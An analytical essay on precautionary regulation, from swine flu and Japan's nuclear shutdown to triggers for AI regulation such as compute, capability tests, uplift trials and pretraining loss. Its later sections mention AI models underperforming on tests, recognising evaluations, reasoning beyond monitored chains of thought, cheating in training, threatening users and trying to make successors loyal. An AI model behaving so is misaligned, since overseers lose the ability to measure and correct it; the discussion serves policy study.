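Past cases give some idea of how regulators go wrong. In the best-known collection, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, most cases are missed harms. Only five of the 34 describe precautionary action, among them the European ban on hormones in cattle feed. According to the Agency, late action on known hazards has caused millions of deaths, widespread disease and very large economic losses.

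These cases show that missed harms can be terrible, but they can't be used to estimate how often such harms occur, because the editors chose them for their lessons about ignored warnings. While preparing the first volume, published in 2001, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precaution that had proved unnecessary. They received no suitable ones, so the second volume includes a systematic search for such examples.

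In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They took them from published literature, websites and interviews with experts, and most came from a few books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if a government had taken some regulatory action, such as a ban, a restriction or a label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (which they set at 67 per cent or more) that the suspected risk was not there.

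Only four cases passed: the swine flu programme of 1976, the American requirement from 1977 to label saccharin as a possible cause of cancer, the US Department of Agriculture's decision in 1971 to have more corn planted in case a crop disease returned in force, and the Food and Drug Administration's long reluctance to allow irradiated food.

In about a third of the 88 cases critics had listed, the risk was real. For example, an official American assessment in 1996 found that acid rain had damaged sensitive high-altitude forests. In another third, scientists had not reached a firm conclusion. The remaining cases included alarms that led to no regulation and precautions that reduced one risk but created another.

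Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count of four false alarms in 88 cases is weak support for this. The 88 are the cases that critics chose to complain about, so the count does not measure the share of all precautionary measures that proved unnecessary. False alarms are also hard to prove. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans, so a mistaken cancer rule could remain in the "undecided" group indefinitely.

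They also leave out false alarms that did harm without any regulation. Vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell after a 1998 study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Large studies found no link. Health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout, so it is fair not to blame regulators, but parents who refused it were acting on a false alarm.

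The break-even rule gives a better reason not to worry about the number of false alarms. When a measure's burden is small compared with the harm it could prevent, most of a sensible regulator's interventions will turn out to be unnecessary. A regulator with hardly any false alarms may be acting too late. The harm done by each false alarm matters much more than the number, and it varies widely. Hansen and Tickner argue that consumers lost little from the delay over irradiated food because better hygiene could achieve much the same result.

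A government can often reduce that harm by choosing a milder response. In the late 1970s, American officials considered banning nitrites in cured meat because they can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. The Department of Agriculture instead required bacon producers to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar chemical that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the first inspections, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the compounds. Cured meat manufacturers generally made similar changes, and residual nitrite fell to about a fifth of its earlier level without weakening the protection against botulism.

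### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. In March, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for the whole country.

His advisers had several reasons to expect an epidemic. New strains typically caused a few cases at the end of one flu season and spread widely the next. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Some scientists thought major epidemics came every eleven years, which made the next one due in 1977. Others thought dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy years.

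These arguments were rough, but the break-even point was low. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the economy $3.9 billion. If vaccination would prevent half of a similar loss, the $135 million was worth spending as long as the probability of such a pandemic was above about 7 per cent. For a repeat of the 1957 pandemic, which killed about 70,000 and cost $7 billion, the threshold was about 4 per cent.

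The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by December, when the Center for Disease Control suspended the programme after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* records 1,098 patients who fell ill with the syndrome between October 1976 and January 1977, of whom 532 had recently had the vaccine. The estimated extra risk was just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme, and probably about as much again on compensation and the legal costs of more than 4,100 lawsuits.

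Even in hindsight, the side effects alone do not show that the decision was wrong. Had all 200 million Americans received the vaccine, that rate would have meant about 2,000 extra cases. Six of the first 107 reported patients died, and the same proportion would mean roughly 110 deaths. If the programme could have prevented half the deaths in a pandemic like that of 1968, it could be expected to prevent more deaths than it caused as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above 0.7 per cent. Hansen and Tickner likewise doubt that mass vaccination was an overreaction, given what scientists knew at the time.

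The stronger criticism is that officials treated ordering the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. They had to order it early because it took months to make, but they could have waited for a second outbreak before giving it to anyone. One member of the Center's advisory committee suggested this in March. According to some accounts, David Sencer, the Center's director, discussed stockpiling with a few colleagues during a break and rejected it because people would fall ill and perhaps die before the vaccine reached them. This worry had a good precedent in 1957, when doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the massive outbreaks began.

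Evidence against an epidemic arrived while manufacturers were making the vaccine. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and an American study of monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. No cases appeared outside Fort Dix in the following months. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Edwin Kilbourne, whose laboratory developed the vaccine strain, still defends immediate vaccination over stockpiling, arguing that it followed from the available science in an unprecedented situation. His defense seems fair for March, but less so for October, when p had presumably fallen a good deal and holding the vaccine ready cost little.

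The eleven-year theory did not last. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) quotes a newspaper that in 2005 counted 37 years since the last pandemic and concluded from the historical pattern that another might be due.

### Japan's nuclear shutdown

Precaution can be too expensive even when the risk is real. Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors within 14 months of the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Utilities replaced the lost power with imported coal, gas and oil, and electricity prices rose.

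Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated how many people died because they could no longer afford as much heating. Their data cover Japan's 21 largest cities from 2007 to 2014. Electricity prices rose by different amounts across the country, partly because some regions had relied on nuclear power much more than others. Between January 2011 and December 2014, the price rose by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region, where nuclear plants had supplied 28 per cent of electricity, and by 15 per cent in Chugoku, where they had supplied 3 per cent.

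The economists first estimated that a 10 per cent price increase reduced household electricity use by about 3 per cent. They then found that deaths rose in very cold weather, and that temperatures below freezing had a larger effect when electricity cost more. From these results they calculated that higher prices caused about 320 deaths a year, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. These cities contain 28 per cent of the population, so the same rate across the country would mean over 4,500 deaths in those four years.

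They compared this with the deaths from the accident. Nobody had directly attributed any deaths to its radiation, though one projection estimated that 130 people would eventually die from it. A newspaper's survey of local authorities counted 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. They concluded that ending nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident had.

The shutdown could prevent only later accidents, so this comparison doesn't show that it was a mistake. Under the break-even rule, dividing the about 1,125 deaths a year from higher prices by the 1,362 from another accident like Fukushima gives a break-even point of 83 per cent a year. On deaths alone, the shutdown was worthwhile only if it prevented such an accident in more than four years out of five. If the next accident had been likely to kill 50 times as many people, the break-even point would be under 2 per cent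 a year.

The estimate of 4,500 deaths is uncertain. The extrapolation assumes that people in smaller towns respond to prices and cold as people in large cities do. The shutdown also caused only part of the price increase. Oil became more expensive in 2012, and electricity prices in Okinawa rose by 14 per cent even though it had no nuclear power. But even if other causes explain half of the deaths, the break-even point is still about 40 per cent a year. The calculation also leaves out the cost of replacement fuel, air pollution from burning it, and the land and homes that people lose in a nuclear accident.

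The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), no longer compared the two death tolls, but it still reported that higher prices had increased deaths in very cold weather.

The government's appeals to save electricity may have done further harm. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that the campaigns significantly increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days. The main reason was that people used less air conditioning. The news site Context reported an estimate of 7,710 early deaths a year from heat between 2011 and 2015. If that is right, the campaigns killed far more people than the higher prices did. They were also a separate choice from closing the reactors, which did not require encouraging elderly people to switch off their air conditioning.

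Hansen and Tickner would not count the shutdown as a false alarm, because nuclear accidents do happen. Counting false alarms therefore misses one of the main ways precaution goes wrong, which is that a response to a real risk can do more harm than it prevents. This harm is also hard to see, because nobody can identify which of the people who died in a cold January would have lived if electricity had been cheaper.

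### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

Both kinds of error feature in a dispute about AI that became prominent in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of the most advanced models write and follow safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons arising from advanced models.

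Bommasani and 16 co-authors gave a more careful version of this view in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They argue that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" measures. They propose that researchers map the ways AI could cause harm and then study the *marginal risk* of each, meaning the risk AI adds to what people can already do without it. Policymakers would list the available interventions and match them in advance to the conditions that might call for each one.

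Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, points out that this last step is much like an if-then commitment. It also warns against leaving all work on the framework until a model has crossed a threshold, because passing a law might then take another 24 months.

The main reply comes from Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that the available evidence is biased towards some risks and away from others, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers can also measure a model's test score much more easily than its effects on society. And a system may work well for years before it fails disastrously, so a good record can be misleading.

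They then distinguish *substantive* rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from *process* rules, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to go ahead with process rules, such as a duty to report on tests, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

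This makes the two sides closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and co-authors want strong evidence for highly committal policies, and most process rules commit a government to little. They too support testing and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues object that they give regulators no particular role in either. The two sides disagree mostly about whether, and how soon, the law should require companies to produce evidence.

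In the earlier example, waiting is worth 3 + 1.9r − 5h billion, where r is the chance that a study settles the question. If a disclosure rule raised r from 0.25 to 0.75, it would increase the value of waiting by 0.95 billion. A government that prefers to wait has a particularly strong reason to want the rule, because it may otherwise learn very little in the meantime.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with similar calls about tobacco in 1965 and climate change in 1990. They report that five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had commercial affiliations that the article did not list. The article later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. These affiliations are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but people with a commercial interest can be right that the evidence is thin, and more evidence did eventually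 clear saccharin.

Other sceptics object to using probabilities at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. They seem right that a precise figure would be spurious. But a government that declines to pay for a measure is still acting as if p were below the break-even point. The objection is strongest against expensive measures, where the decision depends heavily on the estimate.

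Critics of early regulation also worry about what society would lose. Safeguards that stop a would-be attacker from getting help with virology may stop a student too, and strict rules may delay useful products. Regulation can also protect large companies from competition. Testing and reporting that cost 5 million a year would take 0.05 per cent of a company's revenue if it earns 10 billion, but half if it earns 10 million. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting models that cost little to build, but they may exempt a dangerous one. These losses and expenses belong in C, even for process rules.

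The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act on limited evidence may choose measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait may leave society exposed. With swine flu, officials learned more about the same virus from an extra month of observation, but a study of an AI model may be out of date by the time it produces clear results.

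### A trial with laboratory novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) have since studied one of the risks in this dispute in a large experiment, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They tested whether chatbots help inexperienced people do the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They compared people who had chatbots and the internet with people who had only the internet, so their trial measures marginal risk in the sense that Bommasani and co-authors recommend.

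The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the *safety classifiers*, separate filters that block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received objectives and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions beyond safety training. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

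The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

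The interval is so wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

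Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data than the main comparison, but it deserves less weight than a planned analysis because the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished.

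The chatbots were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. This fits the researchers' suggestion that laboratory skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

The trial does not establish that the safeguards several developers added in 2025 were unnecessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices without AI have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a 200 billion loss, which is an expected loss of 20 million a year. If AI multiplies that chance by 1.42, it adds 8.4 million to the expected loss, and a safeguard that prevents half of the increase is worth 4.2 million a year. If AI multiplies the chance by 2.62, the same safeguard is worth 16.2 million a year. A safeguard costing 10 million a year would be worthwhile only in the second case, and the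 trial's results are consistent with both. The trial also does not measure how many novices would attempt an attack.

The developers also have to be judged by what they could have known in 2025. Leading models were already outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, and experts and experienced forecasters predicted that AI would raise the success rate in this trial from 12 to 27 per cent. Given this evidence, a safeguard that a company could later relax was a reasonable precaution. The trial's results do weaken the case for more expensive measures based on written test scores alone, since the models seem to have helped beginners in the laboratory less than those scores suggested.

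Waiting for the trial would not have helped the developers much. It began in June 2025 and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, so a company that waited would have gone about eight months without the safeguards and then received an unclear answer. In the terms used earlier, r was low. Hong and colleagues also needed versions of the models without safety classifiers, which presumably required the companies' cooperation. Casper and colleagues could fairly cite this as a reason to legally require companies to give researchers access.

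We can infer even less from the trial about the models of 2026. Its newest models dated from August 2025, and participants could use those only towards the end. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make fewer errors with genetic sequences, one of the main obstacles in the trial. Users may also have become better at getting help from AI. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies to beginners with eight weeks and the chatbots of mid-2025, and the researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and set the tasks separately, so the success rates do not show how many people could complete a whole project alone.

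## Choosing what the trigger measures

A government that has decided to act on a threat needs a quantity to watch. Ideally, this indicator would change well before the harm occurs, leaving time to respond. Someone other than the regulated company would be able to measure it, and the company would be unable to improve the number without also reducing the danger. The indicator would also remain a reliable sign of the harm as technology changed.

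A trigger should give early warning and be closely tied to the harm, but these aims conflict. The lead standard, for example, uses two indicators. Lead in the air rises before workers have absorbed any, and an inspector can sample it, but two people who breathe the same air may absorb different amounts. Lead in the blood is more closely tied to illness, but it rises only after the worker has absorbed lead. Early indicators usually measure one cause of a harm, and other causes can change in the meantime. An estimate of the harm itself can be both early and relevant, but it depends on someone's judgement, and the regulated company will want a say in whose judgement is used.

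Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. A company that wants to stay under a limit will first look for changes that lower the number and cost it nothing.

### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest AI indicator to measure. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a fragment of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁴, operations. The developer knows the parameter and token counts before training starts, and an auditor can check them against the data centre's records.

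That model would fall just short of the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which classifies general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk and places stricter requirements on their providers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶.

Compute thresholds become outdated as developers learn to do more with less compute. The think tank CNAS (2024) estimated that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every eight or nine months. At that rate, a result that once took 10²⁶ FLOP takes only 10²⁵ a little over two years later. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore miss most of a leading developer's models from that year.

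A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year as spending grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, many of which will presumably be well behind the frontier by then. So the same threshold can produce both missed harms and false alarms. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter for models that deserve closer scrutiny.

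### Capability tests and uplift

Closer scrutiny usually means testing what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives an example much like Karnofsky's, a capability threshold for helping novices with weapons of mass destruction. Koessler and colleagues think capabilities are a better guide to risk than compute, and easier to assess than risk itself.

Capability tests come later than a compute count because they require at least a partly trained model. They also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing research results, on which AI systems' success rate rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Once every new model scores close to 100 per cent, the test cannot distinguish a slightly better model from a far more dangerous one. METR, which measures how long a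 task AI systems can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks at least 16 hours long, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which makes a reassuring result hard to interpret.

Public benchmarks provide little evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic points out that direct evidence has to come from inside the companies, so a regulator that used this speedup as an indicator would depend on the companies it regulates for the data.

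A high score also matters less if a search engine offers the same help. *Uplift* is how much a model raises people's chance of success beyond what their existing tools allow. The Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring it much as Hong and colleagues did, by comparing novices who have the model with novices who do not. Such trials measure something close to the harm, but they are slow and imprecise. Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks of laboratory work, and its results were still inconclusive.

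The choice of baseline can also make an uplift trigger ineffective. Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model that raises novices' success rate by 5 percentage points over existing tools. If each new model adds 2 points and then becomes an existing tool, ten releases will raise the rate by 20 points without any of them setting off the trigger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dealt with this in 2025 by comparing the company's models with the tools of 2021. With a frozen baseline, however, a company may have to restrict a model for giving help that anyone can already get from a rival.

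### Starting from an acceptable risk

Compute, capability and uplift are all proxies for risk, which is the probability and size of a harm. Other industries set limits on risk directly. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

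Engineers can often calculate such estimates from the failure rates of parts. If an aircraft needs only one of two independent pumps, and each pump fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the ways an AI model might cause a catastrophe.

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate people to do so. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the path from an AI capability to a harm. They use it to set the trigger, which is the capability at which risk would exceed the limit, and the response, which is the safeguards that would bring risk back under it. American nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds similarly, to determine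 which safety measures are adequate.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that society will accept an added chance of 1 in 1,000 a year that a novice carries out a biological attack with AI's help, and that 50 novices would try each year. A model without safeguards should then raise each novice's chance of success by no more than 0.001/50, or 2 in 100,000, so the trigger for safeguards should be set at that level. Safeguards that stop nine in ten attackers from getting useful help are enough for a model that would otherwise raise the chance by up to 2 in 10,000, but a more capable model needs stronger ones.

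If there are 5 or 500 would-be attackers instead of 50, the threshold changes by a factor of ten. An uplift of 2 in 100,000 is also too small to measure directly. A trial would need about 150,000 novices with AI to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one success caused by it. In practice, somebody would have to judge which test score corresponds to that uplift.

The exercise is still worth doing because it separates questions that people otherwise answer together. Critics can dispute the number of attackers without reopening how much risk is acceptable. A company that skips this step can choose a convenient capability threshold and then decide that whatever risk remains is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates. They want the threshold to inform decisions without determining them, at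 least until the estimates improve.

### Incident counts

A trigger that counts incidents does not require a forecast. California's SB 53 in effect sets the trigger at one incident, because a developer must report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Incidents are strong evidence that a danger is real, and near misses, such as an AI system breaking into a computer but doing no lasting damage, can give some warning.

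For the worst harms, however, waiting for the first incident means acting too late. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that evaluation after the event cannot work when a single failure is irreversible. A clean record is also weak evidence, because at 95 per cent confidence, four years without a catastrophe are compatible with an average rate of three every four years. A company that monitors its systems carefully will probably find more incidents than a careless one, so a trigger based on reported incidents can penalise companies for monitoring well.

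| Indicator | Earliest reading | How to improve the number without reducing the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Use more efficient methods, or move work to a stage that the rule does not count |
| Capability tests | During training | Train the model to underperform on the tests |
| Uplift | Months after training | Choose a generous baseline, or give participants too little time |
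| Estimated risk | At any time | Choose optimistic assumptions |
| Incident counts | After a harm or near miss | Look less hard, or define "incident" narrowly |

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed *pretraining loss* as an indicator that falls between training compute and capability tests. Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text. In the later stage, which is mainly *reinforcement learning*, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage alone.

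To calculate pretraining loss, testers take text that the model has not trained on and go through it one token at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss for that step is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was certain and right would have a loss of zero. The loss is 0.22 if p is 0.8, 0.69 if p is 0.5, and 2.30 if p is 0.1. Pretraining loss is the average over all the tokens, which would be 1.07 for these last three.

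Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the loss gives the *perplexity*, which is why people also call the loss *log-perplexity*. Lower values of both are better. Here the perplexity is about 2.9, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for this indicator in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* and disclosed figures that companies normally keep secret. The figures measure how well OpenAI's models predict the company's internal code.

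| Log-perplexity | Perplexity (with natural logarithms) | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A later model: groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki expects but cannot name |

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that the later stage of training mostly draws them out. Benchmarks go out of date within a few years, while developers have tracked loss since the early language models. Unlike compute, loss also reflects improvements in method. He thinks this will matter more as AI takes over research into pretraining, which could bring a rapid series of advances as soon as 2027. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a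 METR employee who doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute because it reflects better methods.

Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

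He lists four weaknesses of loss as a measure. Companies test on different text and train on different mixtures of data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any task people care about. It misses advances outside pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do. And nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because text is partly unpredictable.

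Scores are hard to compare even when two companies use the same text. Mowshowitz points out that they depend on the *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose the losses on a passage add up to 250. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens, the average loss is 1.0, but if another cuts it into 200 longer ones, the average is 1.25, even though the prediction is equally good. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this particular problem.

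The unknown floor on loss is harder to deal with. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.62 would remove four-fifths. Limits set at equal intervals of loss could therefore permit larger and larger jumps in ability.

Pachocki also emphasises that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. His table matches abilities to losses after the fact, for one company's models, so the 0.68 to 0.70 range is an extrapolation. Loss may help predict that a new ability is coming, but not whether it will be dangerous. Because the text is private code, outsiders cannot reproduce OpenAI's readings without access to both it and the models.

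### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The main one is that loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared it with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. IT之家 gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

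| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

The second drawback is that developers could game the measure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argues that they could, at almost no cost, change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. A badly designed training environment can reward a model for cheating. Anthropic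 has thousands of training environments and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's first objection is well supported. Mowshowitz makes a similar point, that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. But the objection counts against a limit based on loss alone, whereas Pachocki had asked for "perplexity and other measurements" and named this weakness himself.

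The evidence for the third objection is thinner. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated score for misaligned behaviour fell as its pretrained models grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This would suggest larger pretrained models are, if anything, better behaved. But the comparison covers only four models, all from one company, and Kaplan cautions that models have also become more aware of when someone is evaluating them. A model that recognises the test may score well for that reason.

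Kaplan also concedes that better pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it in the chain of thought, which helps Pachocki's case. Much of the gain that loss doesn't measure comes from written reasoning, which people can at least try to read. Loss may therefore be a better guide to whether monitoring still works than to capability in general, and Pachocki's limits are meant to last until monitoring improves. This is an inference, though, and a direct test of whether a model can evade monitoring would measure something closer to the harm.

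Kaplan's counter-proposal includes such a test. He would track loss, but also the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors based inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor.

A trigger that uses several indicators can catch models that a single indicator would miss. A rule that took effect at a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 145 would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3, and a company would have to manipulate both numbers to avoid it. Such a rule also produces more false alarms, since either indicator can set off the response by mistake. A company can train a model to do badly on capability tests as well as on text prediction, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on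 the tested tasks and by reviewing the company's research.

### Compute caps or conditions on safety

The indicators so far all measure danger, but a rule can also consider how well a developer has protected against it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants developers to slow down enough to proceed safely.

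Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees about the method. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project prefer to cap the compute that companies use for AI research and development. Another of their posts is titled "Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now". A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lifland thinks any decision to block a model will inevitably involve contested judgements, given the current state of risk assessment.

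The disagreement is mainly about what is workable today. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project called a risk limit enforced by independent assessors its best guess at the ideal system. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, slowing research would help somewhat, but the company should withdraw the model. Unlike a cap on compute, a limit on risk gives the company a reason to withdraw it, and to choose safer designs even when they are less efficient.

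The difficulty is in measuring the risk. The group's example of a limit is 1 per cent existential risk per month for each company, calculated from a weighted average of the assessors' estimates. Suppose that three assessors with equal weight put one company's risk at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. The average is 3.7 per cent, so the company must stop. If someone who says 0.5 per cent replaces the most worried assessor, the average falls to 0.53 per cent and the company may continue. Nothing about the company has changed. When experts disagree by factors of a hundred, whoever appoints the assessors largely decides the result, and both companies and governments would have strong reasons to interfere. (The example is also very permissive. Three companies that each ran a 1 per cent risk every month would have a combined risk of about 30 per cent over a year.)

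It also matters who has the burden of proof. Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public" through a defined administrative process. When the science is too weak to settle whether a model is safe, the developer can release it if officials have to prove the risk unacceptable, but not if the developer has to prove the model safe. Testers may be unable to reach a verdict. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, recounts that testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether its GPT-6 Astra model was safe, and that the company released it anyway. Lifland still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

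Caps avoid most of these judgements. In the AI Futures Project's version, a company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors would check how the company used its computers. They would not have to decide which research counted as safety work, because the company would have to publish nearly all the results and code from the 25 per cent. If it used that share to improve its models, it would also help its competitors.

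The rule still requires some judgement, for example about what the company may keep secret, and companies could look for ways around it, such as having a customer generate training data for them. But an auditor with good access can often settle these questions by checking records of what happened on particular machines, whereas an estimate of existential risk can't be checked this way.

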